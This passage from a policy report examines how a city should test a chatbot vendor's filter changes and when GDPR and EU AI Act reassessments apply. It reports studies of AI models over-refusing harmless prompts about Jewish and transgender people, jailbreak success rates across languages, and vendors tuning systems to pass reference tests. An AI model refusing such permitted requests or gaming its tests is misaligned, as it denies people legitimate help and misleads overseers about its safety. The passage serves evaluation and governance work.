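Real filters perform unevenly across languages. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight filter models on conversations in English and ten African languages. Experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers and lawyers, wrote questions meant to provoke bad answers. AI models turned these into safety rules and into conversations that followed or broke the rules, and the filters had to identify which conversations broke them. The study used the F1 score, which combines the share of violations that a filter finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. When the researchers translated both rules and conversations into the African languages, seven of the eight filters scored lower than in English. One of the strongest, the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, fell from 97.3 to 78.3.

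Its larger version fell from 95.1 to 52.0, but only to 81.5 when the rules stayed in English. So a deployer that writes its own filter rules might get better results by keeping them in English, even for users who write in other languages, and should at least test the rules in both English and the users' languages. The conversations were synthetic and machine-translated, and native speakers checked samples in only four languages, so the exact scores matter less than the pattern.

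A lower score can mean that a filter misses more harm or that it blocks more harmless speech. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) measured these errors separately, using about 1,000 test prompts in each of ten African languages. The Llama Guard models and WildGuard tended to miss harm, whereas the other specialised filters were more likely to flag harmless prompts. Two cities with the same minority population could therefore face opposite problems if they bought different filters. The best general-purpose models had much smaller gaps between English and the African languages. For safe handling of prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 out of 100 in the African languages and 98.8 in English, though another OpenAI model did the grading. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 in the African languages and 76.0 in English.

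*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a joint exercise by government institutes from eight countries and the EU, found smaller gaps. The institutes ran prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking through two models in ten languages, and human reviewers judged the answers. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English results. For privacy, English did worse than some other languages, trailing the best one by about 8% on one model and 14% on the other. The institutes call their findings indicative because they mostly relied on a single run and few reviewers.

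English isn't always the safest language. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses to jailbreak prompts in ten languages from 61 model configurations. Twenty-two configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 Grok configurations. Across the Grok configurations, harmful prompts succeeded 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models, by contrast, often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Many of the 61 configurations were the same model at different randomness settings, so fewer than 22 separate models were least safe in English. The results still give a city reason not to assume that a filter works best in English, or that testing only the minority language is enough.

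Filters can also treat dialects of the same language differently. *Not Safe for All* (2026) compared image generators' filters across five English dialects. One text filter censored harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often than the same content in standard American English. Image prompts differ greatly from benefits questions, but residents also write to a chatbot in dialect.

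The subject of a message can affect filtering as much as its language. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three filter models on web sentences that at least one tool for cleaning training data had already flagged. All three flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people: 38% against 22% for Llama Guard, 48% against 33% for MD-Judge, and 68% against 44% for Qwen3Guard. The sentences were not matched in other respects, so differences in content may explain part of the gap. But in a sample of 500 sentences, two human annotators would have kept 91% of what the filters flagged.

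Al Hasan and Biswas found similar over-blocking in a model's own refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and an earlier Llama model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. To look for this, a city can also pair prompts that differ only in the group they mention. In an example from *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a model refused to produce stereotypes about Mexican people but listed some about French people.

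None of these studies compared a vendor's filter before and after an update in a deployer's own product. They help the city decide which languages and groups to test separately, but they can't predict how its vendor's next change will affect each one.

### How the test can mislead

The service usually records whether the filter blocked a prompt, but somebody has to judge whether it should have. A few wrong labels can overturn the result. Suppose 20 of the city's 400 harmful prompts were really harmless, and all 20 were among the 30 newly allowed ones. Only 10 harmful prompts would then be newly allowed, against 6 newly blocked, and McNemar's statistic would drop from 16.0 to 1.0. Staff should reread the 100 changed prompts, ideally without knowing which version blocked each one, which takes far less time than checking all 2,000.

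Many testers use another AI model to grade the answers, which adds errors of its own. In the institutes' exercise, automated and human labels disagreed for 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones. According to Vij and colleagues, the most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the automated grader often accepted. Al Hasan and Biswas found that two AI graders largely agreed about over-refusal but agreed much less about harmful answers, so harmful answers are harder to measure even though they are the more dangerous error.

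Automated graders can also favour some languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight graders the same professionally translated questions and answers in 23 languages. The graders tended to score an answer higher in languages with less text on the web, and Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic were among the most favoured. With one pass mark for all languages, acceptance rates differed by up to 43 percentage points. On safety questions, one grader accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. If the city used such a grader, the grader could pass harmful Arabic answers from both versions of the chatbot and hide part of a decline in safety.

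A separate pass mark for each language helps only if the software can identify the language. When Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English, a standard tool labelled 44% of the prompts as English, and the acceptance rate rose from 50% to 75%. Residents who mix two languages in one message could unintentionally cause the same problem.

Refusals are hard to count as well. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports only 38 outright refusals by Google's Gemma 3 across an entire set of prompts. When the researchers also counted evasive replies, the model evaded 28.6% of prompts from users who said they were Black and 20.0% from users who said they were white. When only dialect signalled that the user was Black, it evaded 5.3%. Evaluators can also overcount refusals by treating broken answers as safe ones. Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with harmful requests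 in African languages because their replies were garbled or incomplete, not because they had recognised the danger. A later model that writes these languages better might then give the harmful help.

The test prompts may not resemble what residents write. The city's records leave out people who gave up after the old filter blocked them, and a public test set may include many prompts about bomb-making but none about rent arrears. Translation adds further problems. Vij and colleagues advise adapting names and cultural references instead of translating literally. Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder particular prompts were in other languages, but a few severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme results. It would be worth asking a native speaker to read the minority-language prompts before attributing the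 18 lost blocks to the filter.

Testing single messages also misses harm that builds up over a conversation. A man might first ask which shelters accept families, then which of them are near a certain school, and mention his former partner only at the end. Paired tests of conversations are harder, because once the two versions give different replies, a real user would respond differently to each. The city can run fixed scripts through both versions, which keeps the comparison fair but makes later messages less natural, or have staff improvise, which makes the messages more natural but the comparison less fair. The city could reasonably model its scripts on those of Abdullahi and colleagues, who used whole conversations of three to five turns, with one version in which the assistant kept to the rules and one in which it broke them.

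Answers vary randomly even when the prompts and labels are perfect. To see how much of D is noise, the city can run the old version twice and compare the results. If D came out at 0.03 with no change, much of the 0.05 between versions could be random variation. Zhang and colleagues ran every prompt ten times. In their simulations, the main pattern they had built into the data accounted for 24% of the variation after one run and 73% after ten. Their models also varied more in languages with little training data, so the minority-language prompts need repeating most. Before using McNemar's test, the city should combine the runs of each prompt into one result, such as whether the filter blocked it in most runs, because ten runs of one prompt don't count as ten prompts.

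Even a test with no failures leaves uncertainty about the failure rate. Suppose the city tries 60 prompts in which a teenager mentions self-harm, and the chatbot handles all of them well. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n (the rule of three). So at 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as about 5% after 60 successes. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in 1,000, the city would need about 3,000 prompts without a failure. The prompts would also have to differ in substance, because 60 rewordings of one question are closer to one test than to 60.

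### Shifts between model versions

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracked how models' refusals changed over time. About every two weeks in the summer of 2025, a system called AI Watchman prompted models to repeat the text of the same 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the prompts and its successor, GPT-5, refused 1.2%, which fits OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 would refuse less.

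About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, compared with 5% of GPT-5's. Excluding those refusals, both models refused a little over 1% of the time. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, since GPT-4.1 repeated hundreds of pages that were longer than some it had called too long. Even so, a city whose refusal rate fell by two-thirds after upgrading from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 should check which kind of refusal disappeared before concluding that the safeguards were weaker.

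Refusal rates on particular subjects also shifted suddenly in ways the overall rates did not show. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20%. OpenAI had announced neither change. Each topic had at most about ten pages, so a few refusals could produce large percentage changes, and the rise on abortion came from just two pages.

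Dai and colleagues therefore ran some of the prompts another 100 times on GPT-4.1, whose refusals on abortion had also risen. The model explicitly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating it the other 12. It always refused "History of abortion" and never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. It refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, though it had not refused that page in the regular tests. The researchers concluded that refusals on abortion had probably increased, but a single run could have shown either a refusal or no refusal for the page on anti-abortion movements.

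## When a change calls for a new assessment

Once the city has measured a change, it has to decide whether to reopen its DPIA. Article 35(1) of the GDPR requires a controller to carry out a DPIA before it starts any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Article 35(11) later requires the controller, where necessary, to review whether the processing still matches the DPIA, at least when there is "a change of the risk represented by processing operations". A review can be much smaller than a new DPIA. It might end with a note that the assessment still holds, or lead the city to redo part or all of it.

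A vendor's update can also create a duty to do a first DPIA. Suppose the city judged that its chatbot was not high-risk and did no DPIA. If a looser filter then made high risk likely, Article 35(1) would require one. The city should do the assessment before switching to the new filter, which is possible only if it gets notice and can stay on the old version in the meantime. Under the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017), controllers must keep assessing their risks so that they notice when processing becomes high-risk. The Working Party was the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has since replaced it.

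### Guidance on reviewing a DPIA

The guidelines require a DPIA for existing processing that is likely to be high-risk and whose risks have changed. Their examples of what can change the risk include a new technology and a new purpose for the data, and a footnote adds functionalities and security measures. Events outside the organisation can also change the risk, for instance if a new group of people becomes vulnerable to discrimination. Some changes lower the risk, so if an organisation stops making decisions automatically, a review may show that the processing no longer needs a DPIA.

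The Article 29 Working Party recommends, as good practice, reviewing a DPIA continuously and reassessing it regularly. Ireland's Data Protection Commission says the Working Party recommends reassessment every three years, but the passage on review in the final guidelines doesn't give that figure. Three years is a long time for a hosted chatbot, because the vendor may replace its model several times in that period.

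The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies an identically worded version of Article 35(11). Its guidance does not bind an EU city, but it gives more detail about when to review a DPIA, although the threshold varies between pages. *How do we do a DPIA?* says an organisation may need to repeat its DPIA after a "substantial change" to the nature, scope, context or purposes of the processing. *What is a DPIA?* recommends reassessing "if anything changes", and lists a newly discovered security flaw and newly available technology among the reasons for a review. For AI, *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?* describes the DPIA as a "live" document and notes that risks can shift while the software stays the same, because different people start using it or users adapt their behaviour to it. The ICO is revising some of this guidance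 after a change in UK law in 2025.

### Whether a changed filter changes the risk

Suppose the vendor loosens the filter while the city goes on collecting the same questions for the same purpose. On a narrow reading of Article 35(11), neither the processing nor its risk has changed. The ICO's test for repeating a DPIA seems to support this reading, and the EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026), which the board adopted in March for public consultation, may support it too. The template has two tick-boxes for a change of risk in existing processing, one for changes to the data processing and one for changes in the organisational or societal context. Neither mentions a weaker safeguard. A DPIA also concerns risks from the use of personal data, and if the chatbot insults a teenager, the harm may have little to do with any data the city holds.

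On a broad reading, a weaker safeguard changes the risk by itself. The EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment: Explainer* (2026) treats protective measures as factors that lower risk. A filter that misses more threats makes harm more likely even if residents ask the same questions. The explainer also lists models and APIs among the assets a DPIA should cover, and the Data Protection Commission accepts that a change to one component can change the risk. Even the ICO's narrower test may cover changes to some filters, because its description of the "nature" of processing includes security measures.

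The broad reading fits Article 35(11) better, since the paragraph refers to the risk and doesn't mention data or purposes. But none of this guidance discusses AI filters, so applying it to them is an inference. The inference is strong if the DPIA relied on the filter, for instance by rating the disclosure of someone's address as unlikely because the filter would block it. It is weaker for a filter that only stops swearing. The Working Party does extend "rights and freedoms" beyond privacy to include free speech and discrimination, among others, so it covers some harms that a narrow view of data protection would omit.

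The city could reasonably use the broad reading to decide when to review its DPIA, and use the ICO's "substantial change" test to decide when to repeat the whole assessment. If a review found a high risk that the city could not reduce, the city would have to consult its data protection authority.

Rating scales, such as the low, medium and high levels the EDPB mentions, can hide a change that calls for a review. In the invented test of the city's filter, the share of harmful prompts it missed rose from 7% to 13%, yet an assessor could call the likelihood "low" both times. The city should therefore compare its measurements as well as its ratings. According to the explainer, a risk of very severe harm may be unacceptable even when the likelihood is low.

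### Triggers in other laws

Several other laws and policies tie assessments to changes, but most of them do not bind ordinary deployers. (The AI Act's rules on updating a FRIA and on substantial modification are separate.)

| Rule | What triggers an assessment or update | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35(11) | A change of the risk | Controllers, including companies and public bodies |
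| California's risk assessment rules | A material change, including one that makes safeguards less effective | Businesses under the state's privacy law that carry out listed activities |
| UK Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023 | A planned significant change to a service's design or operation | Search services and services where users share content |
| EU Digital Services Act, as adopted in 2022 | A planned function likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks | Very large online platforms and search engines |
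| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, 2023 version | A change in the system's functionality or scope | Federal departments |
| Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions | None, because it requires no impact assessment | Not applicable |

The UK and EU platform laws require the assessment before the change, which is feasible because they bind the company that makes the change. A deployer usually has to assess a change that another company has already decided on and may already have released.

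California's rules come closest to naming safeguard changes. They took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025). Under the key paragraph, available in an unofficial copy as myctrl.tools' *7155(a)(3)*, a change is material if it creates new negative impacts, makes known ones larger or more likely, or "diminishes the effectiveness of the safeguards". The business must then update its assessment as soon as feasible, and within 45 calendar days. The law firm Kegler Brown describes the same test and says businesses must review their assessments at least every three years in any case.

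If a covered business used the city's new filter, the rise in missed harm would probably count as material, even though the filter wrongly blocks far fewer harmless questions. But the rule refers to the safeguards that a business sets out in its assessment, so a filter that the assessment never mentioned might not count. The definition also sets no minimum size, so even a small loss of protection could require the business to update its assessment. The 45 days run from the change itself, so a business could miss the deadline before it learned of an unannounced change.

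Under California's privacy law, covered businesses must now assess listed activities before starting them (Alston & Bird, 2026). For activities that began before 2026 and continue, the deadline is 31 December 2027 (Workplace Privacy Report). The law covers for-profit businesses, so these rules would not apply to a Californian city but might apply to a company with a customer chatbot.

In Colorado, by contrast, the governor signed a law in May 2026 that replaces the state's 2024 AI Act and drops the duty to carry out impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It focuses on transparency, documentation and consumer rights where automated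 tools materially influence important decisions, which include decisions about public benefits, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. A deployer in Colorado that relies on an older guide to the 2024 Act could therefore prepare for an assessment that the state no longer plans to require.

### Abraham and Bucknall's three triggers

Words such as "material" and "significant" leave organisations to decide how much change calls for a new assessment. Abraham and Bucknall, whose scorecard measured what vendors disclose, propose replacing these words with three triggers based mainly on how a system behaves. The triggers are meant for vendors, but a deployer can adapt each one to its own use.

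| Trigger | What sets it off | What the vendor would do | What the city could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on fixed safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the model again in full, and possibly reconsider its status under Article 25 of the AI Act | Review the DPIA, if possible before using the new version |
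| Drift | A measurable shift in responses to a large set of fixed prompts | Update its documentation | Inspect the changed responses and correct the DPIA's description of the chatbot |
| Component | A change to a part such as the system prompt, filter, search system or connected tools | Log the change and disclose it within a fixed time | Log the notice and check whether it affects residents |

The component trigger matters because vendors can change much of a system without retraining the model, while most current duties apply to the model. For a deployer, it is also the least reliable of the three triggers because it depends on hearing about the change. The city can partly make up for this by running its fixed prompts on a schedule, perhaps monthly. This would detect many unannounced changes to the chatbot's answers, but not new monitoring.

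The capability trigger needs the most adaptation, because a better score in mathematics is weak evidence about residents' safety. The city could instead set limits on how often the safeguards miss harm and how often they wrongly block questions, both overall and for each language. It should also reassess when the system gains a new power, such as reading case files, even if every test result stays the same.

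The threshold for drift must be higher than random variation would usually produce. If two runs of the same version gave a drift statistic D of 0.03 on 2,000 prompts, the standard error would be about 0.004, so D would rarely exceed a threshold of 0.04 by chance. The D of 0.05 in the city's invented test would exceed it.

Abraham and Bucknall warn that companies could game any fixed threshold by tuning a system to pass the reference prompts while its behaviour drifts on other prompts. They suggest rotating the prompts or giving qualified outsiders access to secret ones, but expect this only to reduce the problem. They leave open which behaviours should count and how to calibrate the drift threshold.

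A vendor is unlikely to tune its model to one city's test, especially if the city keeps the prompts private. The contractor that built the chatbot has more opportunity, because it may see the prompts and can edit the city's instructions until the chatbot passes. The city could keep a fixed core of prompts for comparison over time and add new ones that the contractor has not seen. City officials could also weaken the triggers by raising a threshold after an inconvenient result, so they should set the thresholds before testing and record who may change them.

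### Four test cases

Suppose a vendor turns off a default filter, as Google did in 2024, but the city has already set that filter to "Block some". The component trigger applies, so staff log the notice and check that their setting is still in place after the upgrade. They should also run the fixed prompts, because the developer on Google's forum had also chosen a filter level and still saw a threat get through. If D stays within the usual noise and the miss rates stay steady, the risk in the city's use has probably not changed, and Article 35(11) would require no review. Another department that relies on the default would reach a different conclusion.

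Small changes that add up are harder to catch. Suppose six updates each raise the miss rate by one percentage point, from 7% to 13%. A rule that called for a review after a rise of 3 points in a single update would never apply. A significance test on each update would probably find nothing either, since one point is a net loss of only 4 blocks among 400 harmful prompts. If an update newly allowed 8 prompts and newly blocked 4, McNemar's statistic would be:

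(8 − 4)² / (8 + 4) = 16 / 12 ≈ 1.3

That is well below 3.84, the usual cut-off. But if the city compared each version with the results from its last DPIA, the total rise would reach 3 points at the third update, and by the sixth the filter would be blocking 24 fewer prompts. The city therefore needs to keep the prompts and results behind each DPIA. It should also keep the original figures when it accepts a new baseline. Otherwise it could approve a rise of a few points at each review and lose sight of the total. The city could record these figures in the EDPB template's version logs for the processing and the DPIA.

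When a security fix is urgent, the assessment has to come after it. Suppose the city's chatbot can look up case files, and the vendor discovers a prompt that makes such chatbots reveal them and blocks it overnight. Delaying the fix for an assessment would leave residents exposed, and the EDPB explainer names unpatched vulnerabilities as a source of risk. The ICO treats a new security flaw as a reason to review the DPIA, so the city should find out whether anyone used the flaw before the fix. It should also test whether the fix blocks ordinary questions, such as a resident asking about their own case.

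The city could use California's 45 days as the limit for the full review, and test the questions most directly related to the fix within days. If the vendor also starts storing more conversations to detect attacks, the city should assess that storage separately, because it may continue long after the emergency.

As Abraham and Bucknall frame them, none of the three triggers clearly covers a new optional control that the city leaves off. The chatbot behaves as before, so there is no drift and no safeguard change. But the control may undermine a reason given in the DPIA. Suppose the city had accepted a weak filter in the minority language because nothing better existed. If the vendor then offered a filter that supports the language, that reason would no longer hold. The ICO's advice to review a DPIA when new technology becomes available fits this case well.

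A deployer could therefore add a fourth trigger for any new control that addresses a risk it has accepted. Staff would either test the control or record why they left it off. One good reason might be the cross-region processing in Amazon's Standard tier. Switching the control on would also count as a change, and staff would need to measure the new over-blocking.

### Paperwork and missed changes

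If the threshold were so low that every notice led to a new assessment, staff would write documents about changes that affect nobody, and might soon stop reading the notices closely. Abraham and Bucknall expect vendors to resist fixed triggers because of the compliance work, the exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. They respond that companies in aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have to disclose changes and re-evaluate products.

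The staff time a deployer needs depends mostly on what each trigger requires. Suppose the city receives 100 notices a year and a full DPIA takes 40 hours. Repeating the DPIA for every notice would take 4,000 hours, the work of at least two full-time employees. If staff instead spent 15 minutes screening each notice, 8 hours testing each of the 10 that might matter, and 40 hours on each of 2 reviews, the total would be 185 hours. These figures are invented, but this approach would still save time if they were far off. Screening can therefore have a low threshold, as long as the screener knows what the DPIA relies on.

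High thresholds are more dangerous than low ones because nobody notices the changes they miss. Comparing each version with the last DPIA catches gradual change, but only in things the city thought to test. The city therefore also needs a periodic review that starts from residents' complaints and staff experience. California's rules and the Irish guidance set a limit of three years between reviews, but a public chatbot on a frequently updated model probably needs one every year.

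Testing many groups separately makes a false alarm more likely. If the city checked 20 combinations of language and subject, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 64% if the checks were independent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Requiring a second positive result on fresh prompts would cut this to about 5%, but would also miss some real changes. For the most serious harms, such as revealing where someone who has fled a violent partner now lives, the city should begin a review after one confirmed failure, without a second test.

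Organisations also need to record decisions not to reassess. When a controller concludes that processing is not likely to be high-risk, the Article 29 Working Party expects it to document its reasons and the data protection officer's views. For a safeguard change, a similar record could be a single entry in the log with the vendor's notice, the test results and the name of the person who decided.

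## What the EU AI Act requires of deployers

Most of a deployer's duties under the AI Act depend on whether the system is high-risk, whereas the GDPR duty to review a DPIA depends on the risk to people, whatever kind of software creates it. AI systems can be high-risk because they are certain regulated products, such as some medical devices, or safety components of them. They can also be high-risk because their intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and essential public services.

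The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties were due to start. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October, the first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out only that month.

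| Rule | Applies from | Does it cover a chatbot that only explains benefits? |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, in a milder form since July 2026 | Yes |
| Transparency (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| New bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material (Article 5) | 2 December 2026 | Only if it can produce such material |
| Deployers' duties and FRIAs for Annex III systems (Articles 26 and 27) | 2 December 2027 | No |
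| Deployers' duties for AI in regulated products (Article 26) | 2 August 2028 | No |
| Final deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities (Article 111) | 2 August 2030 | No |

### Duties that already apply

Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) still refers to a "sufficient level", but the adopted article does not contain those words. A short briefing for the city staff who read vendor notices would probably count as a measure. Article 4 doesn't mention updates, but the city should revise the briefing when the filter changes, because an outdated one does little for AI literacy.

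Article 50 divides transparency duties between providers and deployers. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, some AI-generated texts on matters of public interest, and the use of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. Piñeiro (2026) reports in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the European Commission published its guidelines on these duties on 20 July. If the city launched the benefits chatbot under its own name, it is the provider and must tell residents they are talking to a machine. It does not have to tell them what the filter blocks or that the vendor has changed the filter. Staff should still check after each upgrade that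 the notice appears.

The 2026 amendments also affect how the city can test whether a filter treats groups differently. A new Article 4a allows, but does not require, providers and deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or amount to illegal discrimination. The city may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, delete the data afterwards and record why it needed them. It should therefore begin with invented prompts and use residents' real messages only if the invented ones cannot reveal the bias.

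Another condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. This complicates testing a hosted filter, because the city has to send messages to the vendor. The article does not specify whether a vendor acting as the city's processor counts as another party, so the city should ask its data protection authority before testing.

The new bans in Article 5, unusually, refer directly to safeguards. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. A provider may not supply a system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Union's examples of safeguards include refusal training, prompt guardrails and content filters. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material.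 A city that used an image generator for posters would therefore not breach the ban as a deployer if the vendor weakened the generator's filter. If the city launched the generator under its own name, however, it would be the provider and would need adequate safeguards from the start.

### Article 26 after a filter change

The plain benefits chatbot probably isn't high-risk, so this section uses a different example to show how Article 26 works. Suppose that in 2028 the city buys a newly released assistant that interviews applicants for rent support and assesses whether they qualify. The vendor sells it under its own name, so it is the provider and the city is only the deployer. Some months later, the vendor loosens the filter that checks what applicants write and read.

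The city must use the assistant according to the provider's instructions for use, so staff should start by comparing the notice with those instructions. Article 13, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, requires the instructions to cover the system's accuracy, its known risks, and the human oversight and maintenance it needs, including software updates. They must also list any changes the provider planned when it first assessed the system. If the instructions tell deployers to keep the filter at a certain level and the new version switches it off by default, the city has to switch it back on. If the instructions describe a filter that no longer exists, the city should ask the provider to correct them, because Article 13 requires them to be complete and correct.

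Neither Article 13 nor Article 20 gives the city a general right to advance notice. Under Article 20, a provider that finds its system does not comply with the Act must fix, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers where applicable. Loosening a filter would not trigger this duty if the system still complied.

The city must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Under Article 14, the provider has to design the system so that these people can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it. After the filter change, they need to know which kinds of message the filter no longer catches. If they need a director's signature to take the assistant offline, and the director is away for the weekend, the city has probably not given them the authority the Act requires.

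Article 26 then requires the city to monitor the assistant according to the instructions. The scheduled prompt tests and the complaints that the city already reviews for its DPIA would cover much of this monitoring.

If the city has reason to think that the assistant may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) without undue delay, and suspend its use. "Risk" is narrower here than in ordinary speech. Under Article 79, which takes its definition from EU product law, a product presents a risk if it could cause harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. An assistant that had started revealing applicants' addresses would probably meet that test, but a few more insults getting past the filter probably would not.

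The article provides only for suspending the system, and does not mention suspending it for one language or returning to the previous version. Going back to the old filter, if the vendor still offers it, might remove the risk, but the city should agree this with the authority before using it as an alternative to suspension. Suspension would also leave some applicants with no way to apply in the evening, so the city needs to have a phone line or paper form ready in advance.

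The rules are stricter for serious incidents, which the city must report immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to someone's health, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A filter that blocked one ethnic group's messages far more often than others' could therefore cause a serious incident without injuring anyone, if the difference amounted to illegal discrimination.

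Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months may be too short to investigate a change. If the filter changed in March and a pattern of complaints emerged in November, the logs from before the change might already be gone. The city could save a small sample of logs from before each change, with personal details removed, alongside its test results, instead of keeping every log for longer.

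Finally, if the city has to carry out a DPIA, it must use the Article 13 information in it. This links the two laws, so new accuracy figures from the provider should lead the city to check those in its DPIA. But the provider has to report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", so the city may still have to do its own measurements of how well the system performs in the minority language.

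The other duties in Article 26 mostly arise at launch. A public authority must register its use of the system, and may not use one that is missing from the EU database. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is being used in making decisions about them.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 limits the duty to carry out a FRIA to Annex III systems outside the critical infrastructure area. The duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. It covers the city with the rent support assistant, but not a shop with a customer service chatbot. The city's FRIA would need six elements, and a safeguard change could make any of them outdated.

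| What a FRIA must contain | How a safeguard change could make it outdated |
|---|---|
| The deployer's processes that use the system | The city moves cases involving violence to caseworkers, because the filter has become unreliable |
| How long and how often the deployer will use it | A stricter filter turns so many applicants away that the city limits the assistant to office hours |
| The people and groups it is likely to affect | A new model starts answering applicants who seem to be under 18 |
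| The specific risks of harm to them | The filter misses more abuse in a minority language |
| How humans will oversee it | The vendor removes an alert that the overseers relied on |
| What the deployer will do if harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | A blocked message no longer sends the applicant to a caseworker |

If the deployer considers after the first use that any element "has changed or is no longer up to date", it must take the necessary steps to update the information. This test covers changes of any size, whether they make filters stricter or looser, so in some ways it is broader than the GDPR's test, which depends on a change in risk. But it requires only an update, which could be as short as a corrected paragraph, and it sets no deadline.

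The duty to update the FRIA also depends on whether the deployer considers that something has changed, and a city that never looked at its assistant would never consider the FRIA outdated. This excuse is hard to defend because Article 26 requires deployers to monitor their systems, and a city that monitored properly would have noticed a large change.

In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an impact assessment by the provider. A neighbouring city with the same assistant might reuse much of the first city's work. After a safeguard change, both cities should check which version of the assistant the earlier assessment describes. A provider's assessment is unlikely to cover local facts, such as how many applicants write in a minority language or whether they can reach a caseworker at night.

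After completing the FRIA, the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results, using a template from the European Commission's AI Office. The template apparently doesn't exist yet. Aona AI's *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a commercial page written after the amendments passed in June 2026, describes the AI Office as still developing it. A deployer may be exempt from notifying if the authority has allowed the system onto the market without the usual checks, for reasons such as public security. Article 27 does not expressly require another notification after an update.

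The amendments let deployers refer to the relevant sections of their DPIA in the FRIA, or copy them in, where these already meet an Article 27 duty. This saves work after a safeguard change, because the city can correct the description of the filter once. But if the FRIA refers to "section 4 of the DPIA" and someone rewrites that section, the FRIA changes without anyone reviewing its conclusions. The city should therefore include the DPIA's version and date in each reference, and check the FRIA whenever it edits a section that the FRIA uses.

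### Supervision and fines

The Act treats breaches of Articles 26 and 27 differently. Under Article 99(4), deployers that breach Article 26 or Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Article 99(4) does not cover Article 27, so the penalty for failing to do a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) depends mainly on national law. Member states must set penalties for any infringement, but these can include warnings and other non-monetary measures. Each state also decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a city might face no fine for breaching Article 26 or 27.

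The amendments created an exception for systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision, such as those built by the same company as their underlying model. The Office can impose fines for breaches of any applicable provision, including provisions not listed in Article 99(4). This power covers deployers only if they are also the system's provider or belong to the same corporate group. Other deployers, such as a city that buys a vendor's assistant, remain under national supervision.

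### Whether switching off a filter makes the deployer a provider

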